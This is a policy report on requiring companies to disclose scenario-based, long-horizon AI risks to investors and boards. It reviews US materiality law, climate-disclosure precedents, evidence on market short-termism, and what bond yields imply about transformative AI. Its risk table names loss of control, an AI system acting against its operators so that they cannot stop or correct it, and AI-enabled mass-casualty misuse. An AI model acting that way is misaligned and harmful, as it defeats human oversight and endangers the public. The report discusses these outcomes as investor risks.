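# Mandatory disclosure of long-horizon AI risks to investors and boards

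## What companies must tell investors, and why distant risks may be missed

Companies that sell shares to the public must publish information about themselves, including risks that could make those shares worth less. Mandatory disclosure of long-horizon AI risks is a proposal to extend this duty by law. Companies would have to tell investors and their own boards of directors how they would fare if advanced artificial intelligence (AI) caused serious harm some years from now. A long-horizon risk here means one whose main losses would come in about five years or more, which is later than most investors plan for. The disclosure would be scenario-based, meaning that a company would describe how it would fare in specified possible futures. Today, companies usually list things that might go wrong.

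The proposal assumes that markets give too little weight to distant risks, and that publishing scenarios would change share prices and board decisions. Both ideas are familiar from the debate on climate change. How much a new disclosure duty would add depends on what companies already disclose under existing law.

### The materiality test and risk factors

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the share markets, prescribes the main documents. A company files a prospectus, as part of Form S-1, before it first sells shares to the public. Once listed, it files an annual report (Form 10-K) and, soon after an important event, an event report (Form 8-K). What belongs in these documents depends largely on whether a fact is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would take it into account.

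The test is hardest to apply to events that may never happen. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988). In 1977 and 1978 Basic Incorporated publicly denied three times that it was negotiating a merger, although its officers had been talking with a would-be buyer, Combustion Engineering, since 1976. Basic's board endorsed an offer in December 1978, and shareholders who had sold earlier sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only when the parties have agreed on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and held that whether talks are material depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter to the company, which courts must judge case by case.

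Lawyers often shorten the test for whether a possible event is material to probability multiplied by magnitude, the wording used in NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson, 485 U.S. 224 (1988)*. Suppose a hypothetical company worth $100 billion faces a 2% chance, in the coming year, of an AI accident that would destroy half its value. The expected loss is $1 billion, or 1% of the company's value. If the accident were ten years away instead, an investor who discounts the future at 8% a year would value the same expected loss at about $460 million, or less than 0.5% of the company's value. The test doesn't account for time, so a company may choose whether to discount, and that choice can determine whether the risk counts as material.

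The justices also repeated an earlier warning that a low threshold for materiality could lead managers to bury shareholders "in an avalanche of trivial information". They treated materiality and the duty to disclose as separate questions, so a company may stay silent about a material fact if no rule requires disclosure and the silence does not make its other statements misleading.

The disclosure rule that comes closest to covering distant risks is Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for disclosure outside the financial statements. It requires a risk factors section describing the material factors that make an investment speculative or risky. The SEC amended the rule in 2020, in *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105*, and the National Law Review reported that the agency expected companies to disclose fewer generic risks as a result. Companies must explain concisely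 how each risk affects them. According to the text at FindLaw, they must also put generic risks at the end and add a summary of at most two pages if the whole discussion is longer than 15. Because Item 105 does not require a probability, a sum of money or a date, companies have plenty of room to use boilerplate, standard wording that would fit any company and so gives investors little information.

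Armour, Enriques and Wetzer (2021), in *Mandatory Corporate Climate Disclosures*, argue that the materiality test may fail to catch climate risks at all. Where data are thin, a company has to choose between competing scientific approaches before it can decide whether a risk is material, which adds to its already wide discretion. Companies probably have even more discretion over AI risks, because AI has a shorter record and experts agree less about it.

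Materiality may soon play a larger role in what companies must disclose. SEC Chair Paul Atkins wants it to be the only standard for disclosure, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). In July 2026, Atkins quoted a warning about an avalanche of trivial information in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*. He also drew attention to a suggested "materiality overlay", which would let a company leave out information that a specific line of Regulation S-K calls for if it is not material, according to Mayer Brown's *Chair Atkins Addresses Materiality And Shareholder Proposal Reform*. If the SEC adopted the overlay and later added a line on AI scenarios, a company could omit the scenarios by finding them immaterial, unless the SEC wrote an exception.

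### Who answers for a false statement

Rule 10b-5 forbids untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make other statements misleading (quoted in Carlton Fields' *Report on the Possible Impact of Halliburton II*). It applies to anything a company tells the market. Open Casebook explains that investors who sue under the rule must prove roughly what any fraud victim must prove, including the defendant's guilty state of mind. Since 1995, they have also had to meet strict requirements on what their complaint alleges.

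Liability is stricter for a prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a material misstatement in the filing that contains its prospectus, even if the mistake was innocent. Its directors, the executives who signed the filing, and the banks that underwrote the sale are also liable unless they prove that they took reasonable care.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a safe harbour that protects listed companies from private lawsuits over honest forward-looking statements that turn out wrong. A company qualifies if it labels the statement as forward-looking and attaches meaningful warnings about what could upset it, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Two limits matter for AI scenarios. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, so it does not cover the prospectus with which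 a company first comes to market, although courts sometimes protect well-hedged forecasts there on other grounds. It also excludes statements of present fact, so a company may be protected when it projects its losses from a future AI accident, but not when it falsely claims to have tested its models for dangerous behaviour. A cautious lawyer will therefore tend to favour a long list of warnings over a scenario with numbers.

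### The tragedy of the horizon

The best-known argument that ordinary disclosure and planning miss distant dangers comes from climate policy. Carney (2015) made it in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*, a speech to insurers at Lloyd's of London, when he was governor of the Bank of England and chairman of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. He argued that the worst effects of climate change will arrive beyond the horizons of most people who could act, and that they will harm future generations while the present one has no direct incentive to prevent them. Central bankers look two to three years ahead when they set interest rates. Officials responsible for financial stability look about a decade ahead at most, and credit ratings typically cover three to five years.

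Warming depends on the total of past emissions, so the longer action is delayed, the more drastic it has to be. By the time the danger enters the usual horizon, it may be too late. To hold warming to 2 degrees, the world could burn only a fifth to a third of its proven coal, oil and gas reserves. Carney also feared that if investors all realised this at once, the fall in prices could itself destabilise the financial system.

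Carney proposed a voluntary standard, designed by industry, for companies to publish what they emit and how they are preparing for a low-carbon world. Investors would use the figures and analysts would ask for more, in what he called a "virtuous circle". Stress tests, which show how a firm would fare in severe but plausible scenarios, could then extend the analysis further into the future. But he said disclosure would lead to earlier adjustment only if government policy was credible. Ten years later, in *The tragedy of the horizon, act II*, Ducoulombier argued that the focus on disclosure had delayed difficult but vital action by policymakers, and that better measurement helps only alongside the right incentives and policies.

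### Why a price may leave out a harm

Carney's argument joins several explanations that are better kept apart, because disclosure does not remedy them equally.

Investors may lack information that a company has, such as which of its services depend on a single AI supplier or what its own safety tests found. One economic theory predicts that companies will disclose such information voluntarily, because investors assume the worst of a silent company and every company with better news therefore shares it. Armour and colleagues explain why this may not happen with climate risk. A company may also stay silent because it doesn't know its own exposure or fears helping its competitors. Investors then treat silent companies as roughly average, which gives those with above-average risk a strong reason to stay silent. A company also earns nothing when its disclosure helps investors value its rivals.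 A legal mandate addresses this problem directly. It cannot produce knowledge that nobody has, though Armour and colleagues argue that early, imperfect disclosure speeds up learning.

Alternatively, investors may have the information but neglect the distant future. *All Swans Are Black in the Dark* (Naqvi, Burke and colleagues, 2017), a report for a think tank that works to align finance with climate goals, found that analysts forecast a company's cash flows for one to five years and extrapolate from there. Yet most of the value of a long-term investor's portfolio, about 80% in the report's text and two thirds in its chart, comes from cash flows beyond that period. The report listed AI and automation among the risks that markets were likely to misprice. Analysts blamed a lack of forward-looking data, which disclosure could supply. But most of those interviewed also agreed that investors'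 lack of demand for long-term analysis could by itself explain why analysts don't look further ahead, and more disclosure does not create that demand.

Short-term forecasts do not prove that market prices are wrong. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed investors to sue without showing that they had relied on a particular statement, partly on the reasoning that market prices reflect most public information. If prices also reflect public information about distant risks, disclosure matters only where it reveals something new. If they do not, a scenario might still help by making a loss harder for readers to ignore, though this effect is much less certain.

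The remaining case is external harm, which falls on people other than the company and its shareholders. Suppose a stranger uses an AI model to make a pathogen. Most of the harm falls on the victims, all the more because shareholders can lose no more than their investment. The developer's share price may be accurate and still leave out nearly all of the damage. Telling investors more does not correct this, because their forecast was not mistaken. Correcting it would take a rule that makes the company pay for the damage, such as liability or a tax. Disclosure can help indirectly at most. Index funds own shares across the whole economy, so they lose money when one company harms others. As Armour and colleagues point out, this gives them a financial reason to press that company to change.

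### How disclosure could have an effect

Disclosure can change a company's conduct through its share price only if several things all happen. The company has to publish something that investors did not know or had ignored. Analysts then have to lower their forecasts or demand a higher return, the share price has to fall, and executives have to care enough about the fall to run the company differently.

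Disclosure can also influence a company through its board, which is more direct because it doesn't depend on the market reacting. Someone inside the company has to work out the scenario, and if directors have to approve it before publication, they must at least look at a loss that appears in no annual budget. Carney cited the adage that people can manage what they measure. But a board can hand the whole exercise to its lawyers and approve whatever wording carries the least legal risk.

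Regulators, insurers and the public can also use what companies publish. A regulator could combine the disclosures and find, for example, that most large banks rely on the same model. An insurer could raise its premium or refuse cover. This is the most promising route for dealing with external harm, because governments and courts can make a company bear the cost of harm to others. Armour and colleagues list comparison with peers, pressure from investors and better-informed policy among the ways climate disclosure may work. Pressure from investors may become harder to apply. A&O Shearman reports that in September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule that entitles shareholders to place their own proposals in a company's proxy statement.

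### Which AI risks, and how distant they are

In this report, "long-horizon AI risks" means loss of control, catastrophic misuse and sudden economic displacement. These risks threaten frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, differently from the many companies that depend on AI but don't build these models.

| Risk | For a frontier developer | For a company that depends on AI |
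|---|---|---|
| Loss of control: an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it | Lawsuits, and a forced shutdown of its main product | Damage to its own systems, or the overnight loss of a model on which it runs |
| Catastrophic misuse: someone uses AI for a mass-casualty weapon or an attack on vital infrastructure | Liability, and emergency regulation | The damage itself, and abrupt limits on the tools it may use |
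| Sudden economic displacement: AI replaces workers or products faster than the economy adjusts | High revenue at first, then perhaps special taxes or political backlash | Customers with lower incomes, or a product that nobody needs |

Displacement is close to an ordinary business risk because much of the loss would fall on shareholders of the companies AI displaces. Loss of control and misuse would mostly harm people other than shareholders.

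People disagree about whether these risks lie beyond an investor's horizon. The Decoder (May 2026), in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*, reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, put the chance that AI would build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. In July 2026, the list of questions on AGI (artificial general intelligence) on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, reported much later median dates, 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and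 they use a demanding definition, an AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

These people disagree partly because they were forecasting different events. None of the dates is a forecast of harm, which could come before such systems exist, long after, or never. Clark also works for a company with a stake in how powerful people expect AI to become. The spread still matters for the law. If the early dates are right, large losses could fall within the five years that analysts already model. The argument from short horizons would then be much weaker, though the arguments from missing information and external harm would remain. If 2050 is right, AI looks more like climate change. Even then, an investor whose median forecast is 2050 may see a 10% chance of severe disruption within five years. For a company that such a disruption could ruin, that risk is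 material now, because materiality depends on probability times magnitude.

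## Do share prices reflect forecastable changes five or more years away?

If investors neglect the distant future, share prices should respond late to foreseeable events. This is hard to test, because a price that looks wrong to a researcher may reflect a fair reward for risk, or information that the researcher lacks. A good test needs a change that is predictable many years ahead, affects profits and has happened often enough to measure its effect. Swings in the number of births come close to meeting these criteria. Children born this year will start school in about five years, and some of them will buy motorcycles in about 20.

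### What births predict about share prices

*Demographics and Industry Returns* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2007) is the best direct test, covering 48 US industries between 1939 and 2003. In the paper's example, births jump in 2004, so demand for school buses will rise in 2010. Bus makers will then earn more, unless new competitors enter and take the extra profit. Attentive investors would buy the shares in 2004 and push the price up at once. From 2005 on, the birth figures would not help predict the shares' abnormal return, the part of a return that general market movements do not explain.

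Investors who look only five years ahead would ignore the extra children in 2004 and notice them in 2005, when 2010 falls within their horizon. The shares would rise then, and anyone who had read the birth figures a year earlier could have predicted the rise. If investors instead overreacted in 2004, later returns would be poor because profits would fall short of their expectations. So the test is whether old population figures predict later returns, and in which direction.

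DellaVigna and Pollet first used population counts, birth rates and death rates to forecast how many people of each age would be alive in future years. They then used household surveys to estimate what people of each age spend on each good. To forecast 1975 toy sales as of 1965, for example, they multiplied the expected size of each age group in 1975 by what that group spent on toys in the 1960–61 survey. They based each forecast only on information available at the time. Their population forecasts explained 84% of the variation in how fast age groups grew over the next five years, and 70% for the five years after that. Forecasts for the second five years were much weaker for children, many of whom had not been born when the forecasts were made.

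The main results cover 1974 to 2003 and, in each year, the 20 industries whose forecast demand varied most, which often included child care, school books and bicycles. Demand did affect profits in these industries. One extra percentage point of yearly demand growth raised the return on equity (profit as a share of the shareholders' capital in the accounts) from about 11.1% to 13.8%. The two economists then estimated this equation:

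abnormal return in the next year = constant + *a* × (forecast yearly demand growth, years 0 to 5) + *b* × (forecast yearly demand growth, years 5 to 10) + error

In an attentive market, both *a* and *b* would be zero. The brackets below contain each estimate's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty.

| Period and adjustments | *a* (years 0 to 5) | *b* (years 5 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–2003, no adjustment | −1.5 (4.3) | 8.9 (4.0) |
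| 1974–2003, allowing for lasting differences between industries | −2.0 (4.1) | 11.3 (3.8) |
| 1974–2003, allowing also for differences between years | −2.9 (3.5) | 6.9 (3.7) |
| 1939–2003, allowing for both | −3.2 (2.9) | 5.0 (2.8) |

On the first estimate, an extra percentage point of yearly demand growth five to ten years away predicted an abnormal return about 9 percentage points higher in the next year. A full point is a large difference between industries. A more typical difference, of one standard deviation, predicted a return about 5 points higher. Demand growth in the first five years did not reliably predict returns, as one would expect if prices already reflected it.

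When DellaVigna and Pollet tested each future year separately, only demand four to eight years away had a statistically significant effect on returns, and the effect peaked at seven years. Demand further away had no clear effect, which fits the idea that investors had not yet looked that far ahead. This rise and fall is the most persuasive part of the evidence because most rival explanations would not produce it. For example, if the higher returns were explained by risk, that risk would have to rise with demand five to ten years away but not with demand zero to five years away.

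The effect is also too large for simple neglect. Had investors merely assumed an average profit for every year beyond their horizon, an extra point of demand growth would have moved returns by less than it moved profits, which was about 2.7 points. The actual figure was 3.3 times that. The economists can reproduce it by supposing that investors also extrapolate, so that a newly noticed good year improves their forecast for all the years after it. With a horizon of five years, a yearly discount factor of 0.96, and half the weight on extrapolation from the last four forecast years, their formula gives:

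0.96⁵ × [1 + (0.5 × 0.96) ÷ (0.04 × 4)] ≈ 3.3

They chose these values to illustrate the point, so the match shows only that extrapolation could explain the size of the effect, not that it did.

The evidence has weaknesses. The estimates are only marginally significant once they allow for differences between years. A strategy of buying the industries with the best distant prospects and betting against those with the worst earned an abnormal return of roughly 6% a year from 1974 to 2003. It earned about 4% over the longer period from 1939 and 2.7% across all 48 industries, but neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. DellaVigna and Pollet do not rule out some unmeasured risk as the explanation. Their data also end in 2003, before traders could learn of the pattern from their paper. Still, the result is fairly good evidence that investors noticed a predictable change years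 late, though much weaker evidence of how large such errors usually are.

In an earlier version of the work, *Attention, Demographics, and the Stock Market*, DellaVigna and Pollet (2005) noted that their demographic forecasts used information that had been public for at least a year and possibly for decades. This is a problem for a disclosure law, because if investors can overlook census data, they can also overlook a scenario in an annual report.

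### How far ahead analysts look

Share prices reflect roughly the same horizon as analysts' forecasts. DellaVigna and Pollet found that, of 4,144 companies in a database for 1990, about 96% had at least one earnings forecast for two years ahead, 47% had one for three years ahead, and fewer than 10% had one for five. The 2017 study of analysts by Naqvi and colleagues found a similar pattern in forecasts collected by Bloomberg, where 94% of cash-flow entries fell within five years and fewer than 1% were for ten or more years ahead.

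Naqvi and colleagues gave two figures for the proportion of value that comes from beyond five years, about 80% and two thirds, which appear to describe different portfolios. In valuation models for 107 large US companies, cash flows more than five years away made up more than 82% of the value of the shares. The two-thirds figure is for a portfolio of 40% shares and 60% bonds, and bonds repay sooner. About 80% is therefore the better figure for shares alone, though it varies by industry. For utilities, cash flows more than 20 years away made up more than 65% of the value.

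When analysts extrapolate to those later years, they usually assume that cash flows will grow forever at a rate based on growth in the whole economy. That calculation leaves out a lawsuit or ban that would hit one company in year eight. A similar extrapolation would explain the size of the births effect.

The study gives the example of Peabody Energy, a large American coal company. In 2011, Peabody sold 82% of its coal to US power generators. Government figures for that year showed that 92% of planned new generating capacity would use other fuels, and that coal plants made up 77% of planned closures. Yet share analysts' reports from 2011 to 2014 rarely mentioned these trends, and "buy" recommendations outnumbered "sell" until October 2015. Peabody filed for bankruptcy six months later. Credit rating agencies had the same figures and were much more cautious, perhaps because lenders care mainly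 about what could go wrong. Naqvi and colleagues picked this case knowing how it ended, so it can't show how often analysts miss such trends.

When they listed AI among the risks that markets were likely to misprice, they meant economic disruption. Their examples were trucking, brokerage and staffing firms, which rely on human labour.

The study also reported that managers of long-term share funds hold a share for 1.7 years on average. Short holding periods do not prove that prices neglect the future. An investor who plans to sell in two years still cares what the next buyer will pay, and that buyer cares about the years after. This reasoning fails only if investors expect later buyers to be short-sighted too. Analysts' models also may not determine prices. Some analysts told Naqvi and colleagues that they use the models mostly to justify a price they have already taken from the market and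 their peers. The study therefore shows how far ahead analysts look, but evidence from prices, such as that on births, is needed to show that the market neglects later years too.

### Drought and rising seas

Food companies provide a second test based on prices. Hong, Li and Xu (2019), in *Climate risks and market efficiency*, ranked 31 countries each year by their long-term trend towards or away from drought, using a standard index that goes back to the early 1900s. They followed the countries' food companies from 1985 to 2014. Over the three years after each ranking, profits fell by 0.46% of assets in the fifth of countries with the worst trends and rose by 0.61% in the fifth with the best.

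Anyone could have calculated the rankings from public data, so if investors had been attentive, share prices would already have reflected them. But food shares in the worst-ranked group later earned 0.56% a month less than those in the best-ranked group, or about 7% a year. The gap appeared in both halves of the period and remained when Hong and colleagues fixed the rankings at their 1984 values. They found no significant effect in any other industry.

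The study presents this result cautiously because it covers only 31 countries, and the gap is barely statistically significant by the usual test. Most of the companies were small or medium-sized, which makes it expensive for traders to correct mispricing in their shares. The study is also better evidence about slow change than about distant change, since profits diverged within three years. Investors may have looked far enough ahead but attributed each dry year to bad luck.

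House prices allow a test over much longer periods, but the findings conflict. In *Disaster on the Horizon*, Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2019) compared similar US homes at the same distance from the beach. Homes exposed to rising seas sold for about 7% less, and even those unlikely to flood for almost a century sold for about 4% less. Rents did not differ, which suggests that buyers paid less because of future flooding rather than any present drawback.

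Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, found that this risk had little effect on home prices. They used the fact that coastal land is sinking in some places and rising in others, so homes at the same height above today's tides will flood at different times. Their method deals better with the problem that low-lying homes differ from higher ones in many ways, such as their views. But it assumes that buyers know, or that the market somehow reflects, how fast the local land is moving.

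Beliefs may explain part of the conflict. *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?* (Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis, 2020) found that homes facing future flooding sold for less in neighbourhoods where more people believed in climate change than similar homes did where fewer people believed in it. If so, some buyers do care about harm many decades away if they believe it is coming. Experts disagree far more about AI than about whether the sea is rising, so an AI scenario would probably persuade fewer readers.

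### Discounting too steeply

Investors may undervalue the future by discounting later years too heavily, even if they don't ignore everything beyond a fixed horizon. *The Short Long* (2011), by Andrew Haldane and Richard Davies, both then at the Bank of England, compared the share prices of British and American companies with the payments that shareholders later received. It estimated that investors discounted future cash by 5 to 10 percentage points a year more than they should have.

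Even the lower figure makes a large difference over long periods. The table shows what $100 due in the future is worth today at a discount rate of 8%, and at 13%, which is five points too high.

| Years until payment | Value at 8% | Value at 13% | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $68.1 | $54.3 | 20% |
| 10 | $46.3 | $29.5 | 36% |
| 20 | $21.5 | $8.7 | 60% |
| 30 | $9.9 | $2.6 | 74% |

An investor who discounts at 13% a year values a payment due in 20 years as an investor who discounts at 8% would value one due in about 32. A disaster that will cost a company $100 million in 20 years has a present value of $8.7 million at the 13% rate, compared with $21.5 million at 8%.

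The estimate depends on using the right discount rate. If shares were riskier than Haldane and Davies assumed, investors were right to discount more heavily, and the estimate overstates their error. The births study mostly avoids this problem because it compares industries with one another and near-term demand with distant demand.

The two kinds of error also call for different remedies. Disclosure could help investors who have not thought about year eight by giving them a published loss to include in their forecasts. It would do little for investors who already know about the loss but give it too little weight.

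### Doubts about short-termism

Markets value some distant profits. Investors valued Amazon at more than $20 billion at the end of 1999, although it did not make an annual profit until 2003. Tesla was worth about $50 billion at the end of 2017, three years before its first profitable year. Investors would not have paid those prices if they had ignored everything beyond five years.

These valuations are weaker evidence against the births study than they seem. Investors who extrapolate current growth will pay a lot for a fast-growing company, and they can do so without considering any particular event in year eight. Many internet companies that investors also valued highly in 1999 soon failed. Investors can therefore be too optimistic about the distant future in general and still miss a specific danger in it.

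In *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), University of Chicago finance professor Steven Kaplan examined the broader charge, made since at least the early 1980s, that American companies sacrifice the long term. If the critics were right, he argued, profits should have fallen by now, but they were close to record highs as a share of the economy. Venture capital funds, which back young companies for years before any payoff, should also have earned unusually high returns by funding the projects that short-sighted markets passed over, but he found little sign of this over the long run.

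Kaplan's evidence weighs heavily against the claim that short-termism has crippled American business, but it is less informative about rare disasters. A company that skimps on protection against an unlikely accident reports higher profits every year until the accident happens, so decades of high profits could reflect either good foresight or neglect of the danger.

Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, accepts in *Missing the Target* (2022) that some short-termism may exist but doubts that it does much economic damage. Spending on research and development has held up, and the most valuable American companies are technology firms that invest heavily in the future. He also argues that people often blame short horizons for harm that has another cause. A company may plan decades ahead and still pollute because it does not have to pay for the damage. Likewise, longer horizons would not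 make an AI developer's share price reflect harm that the developer does not have to pay for.

### Risks without a record

The births study worked because the same kind of change recurred in many industries over several decades. No one can run such a test on AI disasters. The closest evidence on unfamiliar risks comes from Hong, Li and Xu (2016), an earlier version of the drought study that looked at prolonged droughts instead of long-term trends. It found that share prices underreacted more in countries with little history of drought. This suggests that inexperience makes neglect worse, although drought was still a known risk in those countries and scientists had an index to measure it.

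Investors who extrapolate from past results may also underprice AI risks that have never occurred, because their forecasts leave those risks out. But fear can lead investors to overprice an unfamiliar risk, especially when it is vivid and constantly in the news. The studies of births and drought don't rule this out, because those subjects rarely make headlines.

AI accidents also differ in their timing. Children grow up on a predictable schedule, so the extra demand eventually falls within investors' five-year horizon and they correct the price. An AI accident has no such schedule. If one has a 2% chance of happening in any given year, the chance that it happens within the next five years is about 10%, and a decade from now it will still be about 10% if nothing changes. The risk is already within analysts' horizon, but they leave it out of their central forecast because it is unlikely.

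Even if share analysts looked further ahead, they would not necessarily treat an accident with a 2% chance of happening each year as material. In workshops with Naqvi and colleagues, analysts agreed on a working definition of a material risk as one that would move the share price by at least 20% and had a more than 80% chance of happening at some point. The cumulative chance of the accident would take about 80 years to pass 80%. The legal test is more open to such risks because it multiplies probability by magnitude.

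Naqvi and colleagues also set aside the worst catastrophes, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, as "typically not actionable" for investors. When every asset loses value at once, selling one share to buy another offers no protection, so an investor gains little by studying the danger. That reasoning applies to the extreme forms of loss of control and catastrophic misuse, but not to an accident that ruins one developer or the sudden withdrawal of a model that only some companies depend on. Investors can act on those risks if they know which companies are exposed. Unlike birth figures, much of that information is not public. A scenario could supply it by showing what a company would lose if the event happened, and readers could then judge for themselves how likely the event is.

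## What bond and share prices say about advanced AI

Nobody can test how investors treat AI disasters the way DellaVigna and Pollet tested how they treat distant demand, but long-term government bond prices may show what investors expect from AI. If AI transformed the whole economy, or ended it, a future dollar would be worth much less to people than a dollar today, and interest rates measure how people compare the two.

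### Why rapid growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) made the best-known version of this argument in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*. They considered two extreme outcomes. In the first, AI serves human aims and the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. In the second, AI causes human extinction. Investors who expected either outcome would save less today, because they would expect either to be far richer soon or not to live to spend their savings. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers would have to offer a higher real interest rate (the rate after inflation).

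Economists call the simplest form of this relationship the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g ÷ σ

- *r* is the real interest rate over some period.
- *ρ* (rho) is the rate at which people discount the future. It includes both impatience and the yearly chance that nobody will be alive to spend the money.
- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services.
- *σ* (sigma) measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. A low value means that they strongly prefer steady spending.

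Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. Growth of 2% a year then gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. With σ at 1, someone who will spend 30% more next year will value an extra dollar about 23% less then than she does today. She will lend only if the interest makes up for that and for her impatience, so she needs 1.01 × 1.30, or about $1.31, back for each dollar she lends. If growth stays at 2% but humanity has a 2% chance of dying out each year, lenders benefit from repayment only 98% of the time. They then need 1.01 × 1.02 ÷ 0.98, which is a rate of about 5%.

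The evidence linking real interest rates to expected growth is reasonable but limited. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds have tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Using forecasts for 89 countries, Chow and colleagues also found that real rates rise when forecasters expect more growth. Earlier studies found a weak link or none, perhaps because they estimated expected inflation from past inflation. But all these data come from economies growing at ordinary rates, and nobody has observed what happens to interest rates when people expect 30% growth.

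The evidence on extinction comes from studies of individuals. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cited research from Malawi, where people saved more after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that investors recognise a risk to everyone.

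The prospect of rapid growth from AI does not always raise interest rates. Growth lowers the value of an extra dollar only if people run out of things they badly want. If AI creates new goods that people want just as much, or if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, growth would not raise rates, although extinction risk still would. Rates can even fall when people fear that AI might make them poorer and save as a precaution, even if average growth is likely to rise.

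### Where real rates stand in late 2026

The real rate on 30-year US government bonds ended 2022 at 1.6%, shortly before Chow and colleagues wrote their post. They wrote that either markets were right, and neither explosive growth nor extinction was likely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, people who expected advanced AI sooner could borrow cheaply or bet that rates would rise.

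Others used low rates as direct evidence against early AGI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) called a one-year real rate of 1.2% "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. This is weak evidence because a one-year rate reflects expectations for one year and has almost no bearing on the 2040s. The paper's other figure, a 30-year rate of 1.6%, is more relevant.

Rates have since risen a long way. On 23 November 2026, real yields (the yearly returns that buyers of inflation-linked bonds receive) were 2.78% for 10 years and 3.19% for 30 years, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026) reported that four days earlier, the US Treasury had sold 10-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.903%, the highest rate at such an auction since July 2002. The highest 10-year real yield on record is 4.41%, reached in January 2000 during the dot-com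 boom.

AI is a plausible cause of part of this rise, mainly because AI companies are borrowing so much. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) linked higher real borrowing costs across major economies to bond sales by AI companies and governments. Companies with good credit ratings, led by large technology firms, sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds in 2026, 29% more than in the same part of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026). The newspaper also attributed the rise in yields to inflation and a strong economy. In one week when the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 5.5%, 10-year yields fell by about 0.17 percentage points. This is consistent with the AI boom having pushed yields up, but investors often buy government bonds because shares are falling, which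 also lowers yields.

Expectations of growth may have contributed too. *Can Wall Street keep partying while bond markets burn?* (2026), a market column, argued that investors expected strong growth because real yields had risen while expected inflation had not. It also noted that the term premium, the extra return investors demand for the risk of holding long-term bonds, had reached a 12-year high of 0.96 points. A higher term premium can reflect doubts about government debt or the central bank, so it supports a different explanation.

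None of these causes requires investors to expect extinction or growth of 30%. Halperin made this point in the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) in March 2026, when the 30-year real rate was 2.75%. He said the rate was the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within historical norms. He thought borrowing by AI firms was probably already raising rates, and that markets were still not predicting a transformation with any confidence.

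How much AI risk could such rates conceal? Suppose that 10-year and 30-year real yields would both be 2% without advanced AI. Suppose also that investors place no value on a payment that arrives after extinction, or after AI has made everyone so rich that money hardly matters. If *p* is the chance that one of these happens before the bond repays, the yield becomes:

1.02 × (1 − p)^(−1 ÷ years) − 1

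| Chance that the payment will be worthless | 10-year real yield | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 4.4% |

On these assumptions, the yields of November 2026 would match a chance of about 7% within 10 years and 29% within 30. These figures depend on attributing the whole difference from 2% to AI, so they are not estimates of what investors believe. If the yield without AI were 1%, the same calculation would give 16% and 47%. The 10-year yield is therefore good evidence that investors do not think such an upheaval is more likely than not within a decade. The 30-year yield is much weaker evidence, because even a large risk adds little to the yield when spread over 30 years.

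### How yields moved when new models came out

Too many things affect the level of interest rates to isolate the effect of AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) instead looked at how US government bond yields moved around the release of major AI models. They call AI transformative if it has a large and lasting effect on living standards, including through extinction risk. The July 2026 version of their paper covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from November 2022, when ChatGPT launched, to December 2025.

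Bond yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower 30 trading days (about six weeks) after the release. They began to fall 10 to 15 days before it, perhaps because some outsiders had early access. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

To separate good news about AI progress from bad, the two economists used Metaculus forecasts of when the first general AI system would arrive. The median date moved closer around 17 releases and further away around 13. Yields fell substantially around the 17 releases. The changes around the other 13 were smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

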